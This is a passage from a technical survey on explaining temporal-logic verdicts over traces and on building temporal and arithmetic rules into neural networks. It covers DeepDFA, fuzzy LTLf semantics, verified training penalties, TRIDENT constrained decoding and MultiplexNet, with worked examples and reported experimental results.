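| low₁, req₀, req₁ | none | none | there are no requests to serve |
| low₁, req₁, ¬deliver₀ | req, deliver | none | the delivery serves the only request in the same step |

None of the three traces has a low battery, so the charging rule is true in all of them. Each set is also minimal. In the top row, for example, changing only the delivery leaves the battery low, and changing only the battery leaves both requests unserved.

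The explanations depend on the strong next operator. With weak next, low₁ would disappear from every explanation, and adding one delivery at step 1 would then repair the trace.

The explanations also depend on the fixed length. If the recording stopped too early, the natural repair is to add a third step in which the robot charges and delivers, but no contrastive explanation can include that step. Cuartas Granada and colleagues consider a broader definition for automata, in which a longer string can replace a freed symbol. The verdict must then hold for more words, so an explanation may have to keep more of the original symbols.

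### Computing the explanations

Checking a proposed explanation can be hard even when the trace is short, because the free literals can take exponentially many combinations of values. Fionda and colleagues prove the following results for a fixed trace length.

| Question about a set of literals | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can changing some of them reverse the verdict? | NP-complete |
| Do they guarantee the verdict? | coNP-complete |
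| Are they an abductive explanation, including minimality? | DP-complete |
| Are they a contrastive explanation, including minimality? | coNP-complete |

A reversing trace is easy to verify once found, so deciding whether one exists is in NP. Guaranteeing a verdict means showing that no such trace exists, which is a coNP question. Checking an abductive explanation involves both, because the full set of literals must guarantee the verdict and dropping any one of them must allow a reversing trace. This puts the problem in DP, the class of problems that combine an NP question with a coNP question.

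Contrastive explanations are easier to check because a literal has only two values. The change that reverses the decision must flip every literal in the set, since otherwise a smaller set would have been enough. A checker can therefore evaluate the formula on the one trace with all those literals flipped, and then only has to rule out smaller sets.

A simple procedure finds one abductive explanation with one solver call per literal. It starts with the whole trace and frees the literals one at a time, restoring a literal if freeing it would allow a different verdict. The result depends on the order in which the literals are freed. For the robot, the procedure returns {low₁} if it tries low₁ last. If it tries low₁ first, it frees that literal, because the unserved requests still guarantee a violation, and returns one of the other two explanations.

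Cuartas Granada and colleagues show that, given a DFA, finding the events that forced a decision takes polynomial time, on the order of |Σ|mn² for a DFA with m states and an input of n symbols from the alphabet Σ. Their explanations keep or free the whole symbol at each step, not individual propositions. For an LTLf formula, the hard part may be translating it into a DFA, since the DFA can be far larger than the formula.

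Fionda and colleagues find all explanations using answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of facts, called answer sets, that obey a program's rules. Their program lets every proposition be true or false at every step, derives the value of each subformula from the values of its parts, and discards any trace on which the whole formula is false. Each literal has a switch that can lock it to its value in the recorded trace.

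With every switch on, the program has no answer set, because the recorded trace violates the formula. An abductive explanation corresponds to a minimal group of switches that rules out every answer set when on, and a contrastive explanation corresponds to a minimal group that must be turned off to allow one. Solvers for other logical problems have long had to find such groups, so Fionda and colleagues could adapt MARCO, an existing algorithm that lists both kinds together.

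Cuartas Granada and colleagues use a similar algorithm, and the robot's trace shows how it exploits the duality. The algorithm first tests the empty set. Changing nothing leaves the decision the same, so it extracts an abductive explanation, say {low₁}. The smallest set that hits this explanation is also {low₁}. Changing only the battery doesn't change the decision either, which yields a second abductive explanation, {req₁, ¬deliver₁}. The algorithm next tests {low₁, ¬deliver₁}, which can change the decision and is therefore a contrastive explanation. It then tests {low₁, req₁}, which cannot, and this yields the last abductive explanation. The two remaining hitting sets are larger, and both are contrastive explanations. The algorithm has found all six explanations by testing six of the 256 possible sets.

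### Results on event logs

Fionda and colleagues tested their method on six real event logs, five from a 2020 process-mining competition and one about patients with sepsis. They learned a set of DECLARE rules from each log and joined each set into one formula. They then searched for every explanation of the formula's result on each distinct trace, with a limit of ten seconds of processor time. The numbers and sizes in the table cover only the traces for which the search finished.

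| Log | Traces finished | Abductive explanations per trace, median (maximum) | Literals per abductive explanation, median | Literals per contrastive explanation, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic declarations | 81 of 89 | 21 (441) | 4 | 14 |
| International declarations | 181 of 733 | 83 (621) | 6 | 14 |
| Permits | 312 of 1,478 | 177 (1,087) | 6 | 20 |
| Prepaid costs | 180 of 198 | 43 (797) | 4 | 18 |
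| Payment requests | 79 of 80 | 12 (937) | 4 | 16 |
| Sepsis | 220 of 844 | 24 (618) | 6 | 12 |

The search finished for 1,053 of 3,422 traces, or about 31%. On three of the logs, roughly three quarters or more of the traces timed out. The finished traces were probably the easier ones. In the permit log, the search had found a median of 426 abductive explanations per unfinished trace when time ran out.

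Finding only one explanation is much faster. The first abductive explanation took 0.09 seconds on average and the first contrastive one about a second, although 155 of the unfinished traces produced no contrastive explanation.

Individual abductive explanations had at most 11 literals on the finished traces, and contrastive ones were usually two to four times as long. Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) found the opposite on six tabular datasets, where contrastive explanations were generally shorter, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features.

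A synthetic test by Fionda and colleagues suggests why event logs differ. They built traces that break N separate rules, each requiring some aᵢ to be followed immediately by bᵢ. Any one broken rule guarantees the verdict, so there are N abductive explanations with two literals each. A repair has to fix every rule, either by removing aᵢ or by adding bᵢ, so there are 2ᴺ contrastive explanations with N literals each. Their tool listed all 4,096 of them for N = 12 within ten seconds. An earlier tool, which tries all candidate sets in order of size, could not find any beyond N = 4. The pattern should reverse for a trace that obeys all its rules, since breaking a single rule is enough to change the verdict.

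One alarm can have hundreds of explanations, which is too many to read. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) proposes summarizing them by giving each feature a score equal to the share of abductive explanations in which it appears. For the robot, ¬deliver₁ scores 2/3 and the other four literals, including low₁, score 1/3. This ranking is questionable because the low battery guarantees the violation by itself and every repair has to remove it, yet it scores no higher than the request at step 0. The paper acknowledges the objection that the score ignores the length of explanations, and offers a weighted version. Exact scores also require the complete list of abductive explanations, which was infeasible to compute for most traces in the event logs.

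### Changes that could not happen

The definitions allow any literal to change independently of the others, but in real processes some literals may depend on others. If the robot always needs one step to prepare, it can never deliver at step 0, so the repair in the last row of its table is impossible. The literal ¬deliver₀ is then also superfluous in the abductive explanation {req₀, ¬deliver₀, ¬deliver₁}, because it is true in every possible trace. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring such dependencies can produce a very large number of redundant explanations.

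*Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino et al., 2025) describes an estate agency whose software predicts that a rental negotiation will fail. Of the five altered traces it lists as possible routes to success, one puts the manual check before the automatic one, and two switch between phone and text messages or email. The agency's rules forbid all three. The paper's method searches for altered traces with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidates, and uses the automaton of the rules to block any mutation that would break them. The resulting traces always follow the rules, but a genetic search does not guarantee the smallest possible change.

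A contrastive explanation also does not guarantee the new verdict if other events change at the same time. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) adds a "support", a set of features whose values must stay fixed for that guarantee to hold. For the repair that removes the low battery and adds a delivery at step 1, the support can be just ¬low₀. If the battery is not low at step 0 either, the trace satisfies the formula regardless of the requests.

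### Explaining a network's verdict

All these explanations are exact for the formula. If the formula or automaton is itself the classifier, as with the automata in the previous section, they also explain the classifier's decision exactly. A formula extracted from a network only approximates the network, so an explanation applies to the network only where the two agree.

A contrastive explanation is easier to check against the network than an abductive one. It takes two runs of the network, one on the original trace and one on the altered trace. If the verdict changes, the repair works for the network too, though a smaller repair might also have worked. An abductive explanation covers every trace that shares its literals. With four propositions, ten steps and six locked literals, that is 2³⁴ traces, or about 17 billion. The network may agree with the formula on the original trace and still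 disagree on some of the others. A PAC bound does not rule this out, because these traces may be very rare in the test distribution.

Abductive explanations can also be computed directly on the network, without an intermediate formula. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) did this in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* for networks that steer a robot over several steps. They fix some inputs and use a verification tool to check whether any values of the others would change one of the network's actions. If none would, the fixed inputs are sufficient to determine the actions. The direct method encodes one copy of the network for every step. Verification is already NP-complete for a single copy, so the running time can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Explaining each step separately takes less computation and is still sound, but the explanation can include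 inputs that earlier steps already determine. Bassan and colleagues therefore also developed a method that works through the steps in order and accounts for these dependencies.

*FAME* (2026) replaces exact verification with bounds on the network's possible outputs. If the bounds rule out a different verdict, the fixed inputs are enough to guarantee the original one. Because the bounds can be loose, the explanation may include inputs that the verdict does not depend on.

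## Training a neural network to respect a temporal rule

People often know the rule before they train a network. For example, a factory may have a written procedure that translates easily into a formula, but no network that can tell which step a camera image shows. Labelling every image takes a lot of work, but checking whether a whole production run followed the procedure may be easy. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the grounding from labels for whole sequences, using the rule to fill in what those labels leave out.

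On the production line where nobody may package before an inspection, a perception network estimates the degree to which each image shows cutting, welding, inspecting or packaging. A rule module turns these estimates into a single number between 0 and 1, the predicted label for the sequence. If a run labelled "violated" gets a high number, training adjusts the perception network to lower that number, for example by raising its estimate of packaging in an early image. For this to work, the module's output must respond to small changes in the estimates. Researchers have built such modules either by translating the rule into an automaton or by evaluating the formula directly with degrees of truth.

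### Automata with uncertain inputs

DeepDFA, the system of Umili and colleagues, stores an automaton as a set of matrices, one for each input symbol. The matrix T_s for symbol s has a 1 in row q and column q′ if s moves the automaton from q to q′, and a 0 otherwise. The module keeps a vector of probabilities, one for each state, and updates it at every step i:

qᵢ = Σ_s P(s at step i) · qᵢ₋₁ T_s.

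The module computes which state each possible symbol would lead to and weights the results by each symbol's probability. The predicted label is the total probability of the accepting states at the end. If the perception network identifies every symbol with certainty, the module behaves exactly like the original automaton.

The two-state automaton for the response rule G(a → F b) is in its "pending" state while an alarm (a) has not yet been acknowledged (b). Suppose the perception network assigns a probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 over three steps, and assigns b probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. If a and b are independent, the probability of a without b at step 0 is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

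| Step | a without b | b | neither | "pending" afterwards | "nothing pending" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The module returns 0.81. This is the exact probability that the trace satisfies the rule, provided that all six estimates are correct and independent.

Two other systems, FuzzyA (2023) and NeSyA (2025), use automata. FuzzyA gives each state a fuzzy truth value instead of a probability. NeSyA computes exact probabilities, but its transitions carry logical conditions such as a ∧ ¬b, whose probabilities it must compute at every step. DeepDFA avoids this computation by giving every combination of propositions its own symbol, so n propositions can require 2ⁿ symbols. Domain knowledge sometimes reduces the number. In an experiment with surveillance videos, nine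 propositions would have needed 512 symbols, but Umili and colleagues found that only 32 combinations were possible because, for example, a person cannot walk and run at once.

All three systems need the automaton before training starts, and it can be far larger than the formula. They also have to process the steps of a sequence in order, which makes poor use of hardware built for parallel computation.

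### Evaluating the formula with degrees of truth

T-ILR (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) and its successor ∂LTLf (Andreoni and colleagues, 2026) do not use an automaton. Both methods compute a value between 0 and 1 for every subformula at every step, starting with the smallest subformulas. "Eventually" combines the values from the current step to the last with "or", and "always" combines them with "and". Fuzzy logic defines "and" and "or" in several ways, all of which agree with ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1.

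| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| α and β | min(α, β) | αβ | max(0, α + β − 1) |
| α or β | max(α, β) | α + β − αβ | min(1, α + β) |
| not α | 1 − α | 1 − α | 1 − α |
| if α then β | max(1 − α, β) | 1 − α + αβ | min(1, 1 − α + β) |

The definitions give quite different results for the response rule, even on the short trace above.

| | F b at steps 0, 1, 2 | a → F b at steps 0, 1, 2 | G(a → F b) |
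|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.81, 0.79, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.98, 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1.00, 1.00, 0.70 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Gödel value depends only on the estimate of 0.7 for b at the last step. The Łukasiewicz operators add up weak evidence, so values of 0.3 and 0.7 for b are enough to make "eventually b" completely true. The Product operators give 0.78 instead of the exact 0.81 because they treat the parts of a formula as independent events, even though the same b at step 2 can answer an alarm at any of the three steps.

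Logically equivalent formulas can also have different values. Under Gödel semantics, all the usual equivalences between temporal operators hold, but Andreoni and colleagues show that some fail under the other two. For example, "weak until" normally means the same as "until or always", but on one two-step trace their values under Product semantics are 0.764 and 0.792. The precedence rule can be written in either form, so the choice would slightly alter training. Exact probabilities avoid this problem because they depend only on which traces satisfy the rule.

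Sequence length affects the three definitions differently. If p has the value 0.99 at each of 200 steps, "always p" has the value 0.99 under Gödel, about 0.13 under Product and 0 under Łukasiewicz. The Product value is a reasonable probability, because p will usually fail at least once in 200 independent steps that are each 99% certain. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, however, the module would predict "violated" from step 69 onwards, although p is almost certainly true at each step. The perception network can compensate by assigning p a higher value. At 0.9999 per step, the Product value after 200 steps is 0.98.

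T-ILR uses the Gödel definitions and adds a refinement step. It links the rule φ to the label y with the formula (φ → y) ∧ (¬φ → ¬y), starts with y = 0, and searches for a small change to all the values that makes this formula completely true. For example, if a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, the smallest change that makes "a or b" completely true is raising b to 1. The changed value of y is the predicted label.

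### Which images the training signal reaches

Training can improve the perception network's output for an image only if changing that output would change the predicted label. Under Gödel semantics, only one estimate in the sequence affects the label. In the example, that estimate is b at step 2, so training would not change the other five, even if they were wrong. Which estimate training changes depends largely on the network's random initial weights, and the effects of bad initial weights can be hard to correct.

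The Łukasiewicz operators often provide no signal. In the example, the value stays at 1 after any small change to the six estimates, even if the sequence's true label is "violated". For "always" over n steps, Andreoni and colleagues explain that a signal exists only if the average value exceeds (n − 1)/n. With ten steps, the average must exceed 0.9, which is true of only one in 3.6 million random lists of ten values.

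Under Product semantics, nearly every estimate receives some training signal. When the true label is "satisfied", cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the predicted value. For "always p" this equals −ln p₀ − ln p₁ − …, so each image contributes its own term and the signal does not weaken as sequences get longer.

### Results on image sequences

The first comparison seemed to favour direct evaluation over automata. In 2025, Andreoni and colleagues tested T-ILR and FuzzyA on sequences of handwritten digits, with each sequence labelled only by whether it satisfied a DECLARE formula. On 20 simple formulas, with one symbol per image, T-ILR classified 88% of images correctly and FuzzyA 84%. The gap was wider on harder tasks. With four propositions and up to 20 images per sequence, T-ILR reached 60% after an average of four minutes of training, while FuzzyA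 reached 25% after an average of 45 minutes, with two of its five runs stopped at the one-hour limit.

In 2026, Andreoni and colleagues gave each method 1,000 sequences of 2 to 10 steps, with three images at each step, and held back 200 sequences for testing. The images showed digits or items of clothing. Each formula combined one to four DECLARE rules, and each rule added two kinds of image to distinguish. The table shows results for the hardest formulas, which had eight kinds of image, averaged over four combinations of rules and image types.

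| Method | Images correct | Sequences correct | Seconds per pass through the data, rule module only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∂LTLf, Product | 89% | 96% | 0.06 |
| FuzzyA, revised | 89% | 96% | 3.5 |
| NeSyA | 88% | 96% | 7.8 |
| ∂LTLf, Łukasiewicz | 38% | 88% | 0.04 |
| ∂LTLf, Gödel | 20% | 86% | 0.04 |
| T-ILR | 20% | 86% | 0.4 |
| FuzzyA, original | 20% | 87% | 3.3 |
| Transformer, no rule | 19% | 88% | 0.02 |
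| Recurrent network, no rule | 17% | 85% | 0.002 |

The revised FuzzyA uses ordinary cross-entropy and rescales the state values at each step. Image accuracy rose from 20% to 89%, and Andreoni and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the new loss. FuzzyA's poor results in 2025 were therefore probably due to its loss function rather than its automaton. T-ILR's accuracy was identical to that of plain Gödel evaluation in every reported test, so its refinement step seems to have increased running time without improving accuracy.

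The choice of operators mattered far more than the choice between automata and direct evaluation. With two kinds of image, Gödel evaluation classified 99.9% of images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 62% with four kinds and 32% with six. The Product version's accuracy fell more slowly, from 99.9% to 89%.

A model can label most sequences correctly while barely learning to recognise the symbols. The transformer without a rule labelled 88% of sequences correctly but recognised only 19% of the images, when guessing would give 12.5%. This is probably because most sequences had the same label. A separate experiment used formulas chosen to keep the labels roughly balanced. In that experiment, Gödel evaluation with eight kinds of image labelled only 50 to 57% of sequences correctly.

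That experiment varied the sequence length. With eight kinds of image, the three best methods performed as follows at 20 and 200 steps.

| Method | Images correct | Sequences correct | Seconds per pass, rule module only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∂LTLf, Product | 95.8% → 95.6% | 95.3% → 94.7% | 0.16 → 1.6 |
| FuzzyA, revised | 95.3% → 92.2% | 94.0% → 86.3% | 2.3 → 24 |
| NeSyA | 95.8% → 95.0% | 95.5% → 92.9% | 3.4 → 33 |

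With four kinds of image, all three methods continued to classify about 98% of images correctly, and at 200 steps ∂LTLf was more than 400 times as fast as either competitor. This comparison leaves out the time spent building the automaton, so the real difference is larger. The researchers do not know why the automaton methods lost accuracy on the longer sequences.

The experiment with long sequences tested whether a method can cope with many irrelevant images, but hardly tested reasoning over long periods. The formula with eight kinds of image combined four precedence rules, and whether a trace obeys such a rule depends only on which of the rule's two events comes first. In random sequences, one of the two usually appears within the first ten steps or so.

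Umili and colleagues compared DeepDFA with NeSyA, FuzzyA and networks without rules. They trained on digit sequences of up to five steps and tested on sequences of 10 and 15. DeepDFA was slightly ahead of NeSyA and well ahead of FuzzyA. The averages include only the best seven of ten runs by training accuracy for each method and formula, so they understate how often training fails.

The surveillance videos are the most realistic test, although their labels covered every frame. The task was to tell whether two people were meeting, moving together or doing neither, given a three-state automaton that defines these activities. DeepDFA and NeSyA both reached an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for a transformer and 0.56 for a recurrent network. The lead over the transformer could well be chance, because there were only three test videos, the scores varied by 0.11 to 0.21 between runs, and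 each method's score is for the learning rate that did best on the test videos.

### A penalty with a machine-checked proof

The systems above keep the rule in the classifier after training. A developer who expects every output to obey a rule can instead use the rule as a penalty during training and discard it afterwards. It is easy to make mistakes when implementing such a penalty by hand. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) report in *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* that an earlier system for robot paths mishandled the end of a finite trace, and that its code differed from the published mathematics. They therefore wrote their penalty in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof.

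The penalty for x ≤ y is the amount by which x exceeds y, or 0 if it does not. "And" takes the larger of two penalties and "or" takes the smaller. The temporal operators work through the trace step by step. Because the ordinary maximum is not differentiable everywhere, training uses the softened version

max_γ(a, b) = γ ln(e^{a/γ} + e^{b/γ}),

which approaches the ordinary maximum as γ approaches 0. The minimum has a similar replacement.

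Chevallier and colleagues proved three main results for every formula in their language and every trace. First, the penalty without softening is never negative. Second, as γ approaches 0, the penalty approaches 0 if and only if the trace satisfies the formula. Third, the function they use as the penalty's derivative is its true derivative. Isabelle then generated the code from the verified definitions, which avoids the errors a programmer might make when translating the mathematics by hand.

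The penalty exactly reflects whether a path obeys the rule only in the limit as γ approaches zero, but training needs a positive γ. The researchers used 0.005, the smallest value that gave stable results. With this value, a path that stays far outside a forbidden area for 100 steps still has a penalty of about 0.023. Conversely, if x exceeds y by 0.01 at each of 20 steps, the path violates "eventually x ≤ y", but its penalty is about −0.004. The penalty alone therefore can't show whether a path obeys the rule. In addition, the theorems assume real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which round and can overflow.

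The proof does not cover the trained network either. In the experiments, a network learned to imitate a demonstrated path, with a penalty for breaking rules such as avoiding a disk or visiting certain points. The paths changed as intended, but some still broke their rules slightly because obeying them conflicted with imitating the demonstration. As with any soft constraint, the network may also break the rule on a new input.

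### When the symbols are wrong

Keeping the rule in the classifier gives a stronger guarantee, but it covers only the connection between the predicted symbols and the label, and even that can fail with fuzzy or probabilistic values. In the example with p at 0.99 for 200 steps, rounding each value to 0 or 1 gives a trace that satisfies "always p", but the Product module predicts "violated". Gödel evaluation avoids this problem because, if no estimate is exactly 0.5, the formula's value is above 0.5 if and only if the rounded trace satisfies the formula. The Gödel operators are the only ones of the three whose label always matches the rule, but they also learn worst. A practical solution is to train with Product operators, then round the symbols and evaluate the formula in ordinary logic.

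The label is then exactly right for the predicted symbols, but those symbols may not match the images. If the perception network gets 98% of images right and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 50 images in a sequence right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In practice, errors are often correlated. Poor lighting, for example, could cause many errors in one sequence and none in the others. At the same overall accuracy, more sequences would then be completely correct, but those with errors would have more of them.

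The network can label a sequence correctly even when it gets some of the symbols wrong. In the 200-step experiment, each sequence contained 600 images and ∂LTLf classified 95.6% of the images correctly, so almost every sequence must have contained errors. It still labelled 94.7% of sequences correctly, because most of the errors were on images that could not affect the label. But a single error can make the label wrong, for example if the network misses the only acknowledgement after the last alarm.

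### Satisfying a rule for the wrong reason

A network can also learn the wrong symbols and still give the right labels. If a network learns to recognise alarms (a) only from a penalty for violating G(a → F b), it can bring the penalty to zero by never reporting an alarm. Labels for whole sequences rule out this shortcut if some sequences are labelled "violated", because the network must report an alarm to classify those correctly.

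Other shortcuts remain possible no matter how many labelled sequences the network is trained on. Umili and colleagues describe a robot in a grid world that has to visit a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order, with rewards as the only feedback. If the robot receives a reward only on completing the task, the network can infer that the last item was one of the three, but not which one. An extra reward for each new item gives more information about when the robot reached something. The network still cannot learn which item is which, because swapping any two would leave every reward unchanged. This confusion would matter only if someone used the same network for a task that requires the robot to avoid the lava.

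Chevallier and colleagues encountered a shortcut even though the grounding was correct. They optimised a path of 50 points to stay at least 0.1 away from a given position at every time step. The path sped up and jumped across the forbidden disk between two steps. The trace still satisfied the formula because no point lay inside the disk. Adding limits on speed and acceleration produced a wide curve around the disk. The speed limit alone would not have been enough, because it allowed steps of 0.15, and a path could still cut about 0.03 into the disk between two points on its edge.

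In another experiment, the intended path visited four points in a fixed order and made two loops. The full formula nested four "eventually" operators, and each training step took more than 70 times as long as with a simpler formula that fixed only the order within two pairs of points. A path made of separate points could satisfy the simpler formula by visiting the pairs in an unintended order. When the network instead produced the settings of a smooth movement model, the path consistently made both loops with the same formula, so the intended behaviour came from the movement model rather than the rule.

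A high score on sequence labels does not rule out these mistakes. The most direct way to check for wrong symbols is to label a small sample of individual images and see whether the network recognises them. Detecting whether a path jumps over an obstacle requires checking what happens between the recorded steps.

### Enforcing a rule while generating a sequence

A stronger guarantee is possible for networks that produce a sequence one piece at a time, such as language models. *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) uses an automaton to restrict what such a model may produce next, without retraining it. It first computes the fewest tokens (word fragments) needed to get from each state of the automaton to an accepting state. At each step, it then blocks any token that would lead to a state from which no accepting state can be reached in the number of tokens left.

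One example requires a text to contain the words "cat" and "politician" before it ends. In the model's vocabulary, "politician" takes three tokens, while "cat" and the end marker take one each, so the initial distance to an accepting state is five. Ending the text before both words appear would lead to a state from which no accepting state is reachable. That state's distance is infinite, so the method never allows the move.

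The method uses beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at once. It also favours tokens that bring the automaton closer to acceptance, and favours them more strongly as the text nears the length limit. At the limit, only texts at distance zero can remain, and these are exactly the texts that satisfy the formula. Collura and colleagues prove that the search returns such a text if the initial distance is within the length limit. They do not guarantee that it is the most probable such text, which is much harder to find.

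Unlike a penalty, this guarantee covers every sequence the method returns, whatever the model has learned. It is easier to interpret for text than for images, because a program can check directly whether a word occurs. But it ensures only that the text meets the rule's literal wording, so a text that adds "cat" and "politician" at the end, unconnected to the rest, would satisfy the rule.

Collura and colleagues also apply the method to sequences of image labels. If the true sequence is known to obey the rule, the method can correct the perception network's errors. The same correction would be harmful in monitoring, because if a worker packages a product before the inspection, a method that enforces the packaging rule must change at least one predicted label, which removes the violation from the output.

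## Building a logical constraint into the output layer

Engineers can also build rules into networks that output numbers or labels instead of sequences. The layer that replaces a fish score with the larger of the fish and shark scores enforces one simple rule, but someone had to design it by hand. In 2022, Hoernle and colleagues published MultiplexNet, a general method for turning a rule in linear arithmetic into an output layer.

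### The penalties that came first

Before MultiplexNet, the two best-known ways to train a network under such rules were semantic loss and DL2. Both penalize violations, so the constraints are soft.

Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies to yes-or-no outputs. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that labels drawn at random according to the network's outputs satisfy the rule. Suppose the rule is that every shark is a fish, and a network gives "shark" a probability of 0.8 and "fish" 0.9, with the two independent. The rule forbids only a shark that is not a fish, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The labels satisfy the rule with probability 0.92, so the loss is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08.

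DL2 (Fischer et al., 2019) also handles comparisons between numbers. Its penalty is zero if the output satisfies the rule and otherwise measures how far the output is from satisfying it.

### One transformation for each alternative

MultiplexNet starts with a rule Φ in disjunctive normal form, φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φ_K. For each alternative φ_k, the designer adds a branch to the network's last layer, a function h_k that turns any raw output x̃ into a value that satisfies φ_k.

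The construction uses the softplus function g(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is positive for every z. To make x at least 2, the branch outputs 2 + g(x̃). To make x at most −2, the branch outputs −2 − g(−x̃). If the alternative requires a fixed value, the branch outputs that value and ignores x̃.

For an interval a < x < b, the branch uses softplus twice:

x = b − g(c − g(x̃)), where c = ln(e^{b−a} − 1).

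Writing out the softplus functions gives

x = b − ln(1 + (e^{b−a} − 1)/(1 + e^{x̃})).

The denominator 1 + e^{x̃} is always greater than 1, so the fraction lies strictly between 0 and e^{b−a} − 1. The logarithm then lies strictly between 0 and b − a, so x lies strictly between a and b.

With a = 0 and b = 1, the constant c is about 0.541. A raw output of 0 has a softplus of 0.693, so x = 1 − g(−0.152), or about 0.38. Raw outputs of −5 and 5 become about 0.004 and 0.989. Every raw output gives a value between 0 and 1, although a computer may round a value very close to 1 to exactly 1.

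The pump rule from the first section, (p = 0 ∧ f = 0) ∨ (p = 1 ∧ f ≥ 2 ∧ f ≤ 5), needs two branches. The first always outputs a stopped pump and no flow. The second sets p to 1 and keeps the flow between 2 and 5, so a raw flow of 0 becomes about 2.64.

For any raw output, h_k(x̃) satisfies φ_k by construction. Φ is true whenever one of its alternatives is true, so the output is guaranteed to satisfy Φ for any branch the network uses and any weights.

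The proof assumes that the network returns the output of a single branch. Averaging the two pump branches would give p = 0.5 and a flow of 1.32, which satisfies neither alternative. The proof also assumes that every branch is defined for every raw output.

### When no value is allowed

Hoernle and colleagues illustrate how branches handle several conditions with the alternative (x > y + 2) ∧ (x < 5), and state that y does not need to be constrained. Their printed formula has misplaced brackets and always gives a negative x. They presumably intended the interval formula above with a = y + 2 and b = 5.

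At y = 1, this version works and keeps x between 3 and 5. But at y = 4, x would have to be above 6 and below 5. The constant c becomes ln(e^{−1} − 1), which is undefined because e^{−1} − 1 is negative. The proof does not cover this case because no function h satisfies the alternative.

The rule implies that y must be below 3, although this limit does not appear in the formula. If y is another output of the network, the designer can first set y = 3 − g(−ỹ), which is always below 3, and then place x between y + 2 and 5. In general, the designer must give each variable a value that leaves room for the variables that depend on it. With many variables and rules, finding these implied conditions requires an algorithm. If y is instead an input that can take the value 4, no output layer can guarantee the rule, because no x satisfies it when y = 4.

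### Learning which alternative to use

Besides its raw outputs, the network produces a probability π_k for each branch. In training, the raw output goes through every branch, and each result has its own loss ℓ_k, such as a squared error. Training minimises

Σ_k π_k (ℓ_k + ln π_k).

Suppose the pump is on and the true flow is 3. The first branch outputs 0 for both values and has a squared error of 1² + 3² = 10. The second outputs a flow of 2.64 and has an error of about 0.13. With equal probabilities for the two branches, the objective is about 4.37. Giving the second branch all the probability reduces it to 0.13, so training shifts probability towards that branch.

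For fixed losses, the objective is lowest when π_k is proportional to e^{−ℓ_k}, so a branch whose loss is 3 lower than another's gets about 20 times its probability. Without the term ln π_k, the minimum would always put all the probability on the lowest-loss branch, even if another branch were almost as good.

Hoernle and colleagues derive the objective by treating the choice of branch as an unobserved variable in a probabilistic model. If the losses are negative log-likelihoods and all branches have equal prior probability, minimising the objective maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data.

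In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin train an ordinary network and then repair it, instead of building the rule into a layer. A solver searches for an input on which the network breaks the rule. In their example, inputs of 0 or less must give outputs of 0 or less, but a small network outputs 10 for the input −3. The method finds the nearest allowed output, 0, adds the pair (−3, 0) and similar ones to the training data, and trains again. This repeats until the solver finds no counterexample, which proves that the network obeys the rule on all inputs. The loop can take very long or fail to end.

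### What the experiments showed

In the first experiment, the data lay in six rectangular regions of a plane, and the rule allowed eight boxes that also covered some empty space. Hoernle and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, networks that learn to generate data similar to their training data, on 100 to 1,000 points. At every data size, the MultiplexNet version fitted held-out data better than both a version without the rule and one with a DL2 penalty, and it never produced a point outside the boxes.

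Two of the boxes contained no data, but when Hoernle and colleagues generated new points by choosing a branch at random, some landed in those boxes. If the eight branches were equally likely, about a quarter of the points would be expected to land there. The data satisfied the rule, but the rule did not exclude the empty boxes, so a generated point could satisfy it and still be unrealistic. Hoernle and colleagues suggest learning how likely each branch is, but they did not try it.

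The second experiment tested whether a rule can replace labels. Each example consisted of four unlabeled images of handwritten digits that formed a correct sum, such as 7 + 5 = 12. An unsupervised model can group similar digits but cannot match each group to its number. The rule had 100 alternatives, one for each pair of digits being added.

The arithmetic determines which digit each group represents. The sum 0 + 0 = 00 is correct only if the repeated symbol means zero. Given that, 5 + 5 = 10 is possible only if the two remaining symbols mean 5 and 1, and the other digits follow. The method could therefore avoid the kind of confusion in the grid-world example. It identified 97.5% of held-out digits correctly in its best five runs, which were chosen by validation loss, without using labels, because the results depended heavily on the initial weights. This dependence may arise because calling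 every image a zero also satisfies the rule, so only the requirement to reproduce the images discourages that solution.

The third experiment used CIFAR-100, a dataset whose 100 image classes form 20 groups, such as trees. The rule required the network to give one group a very high probability, for example at least 95%. The hierarchical model in the table is a hand-designed network that predicts the group first and then the class.

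| Model | Class correct | Group correct | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 75.0% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| DL2 penalty | 75.3% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Hierarchical model | 71.2% | 84.7% | 100% |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4% | 85.4% | 100% |

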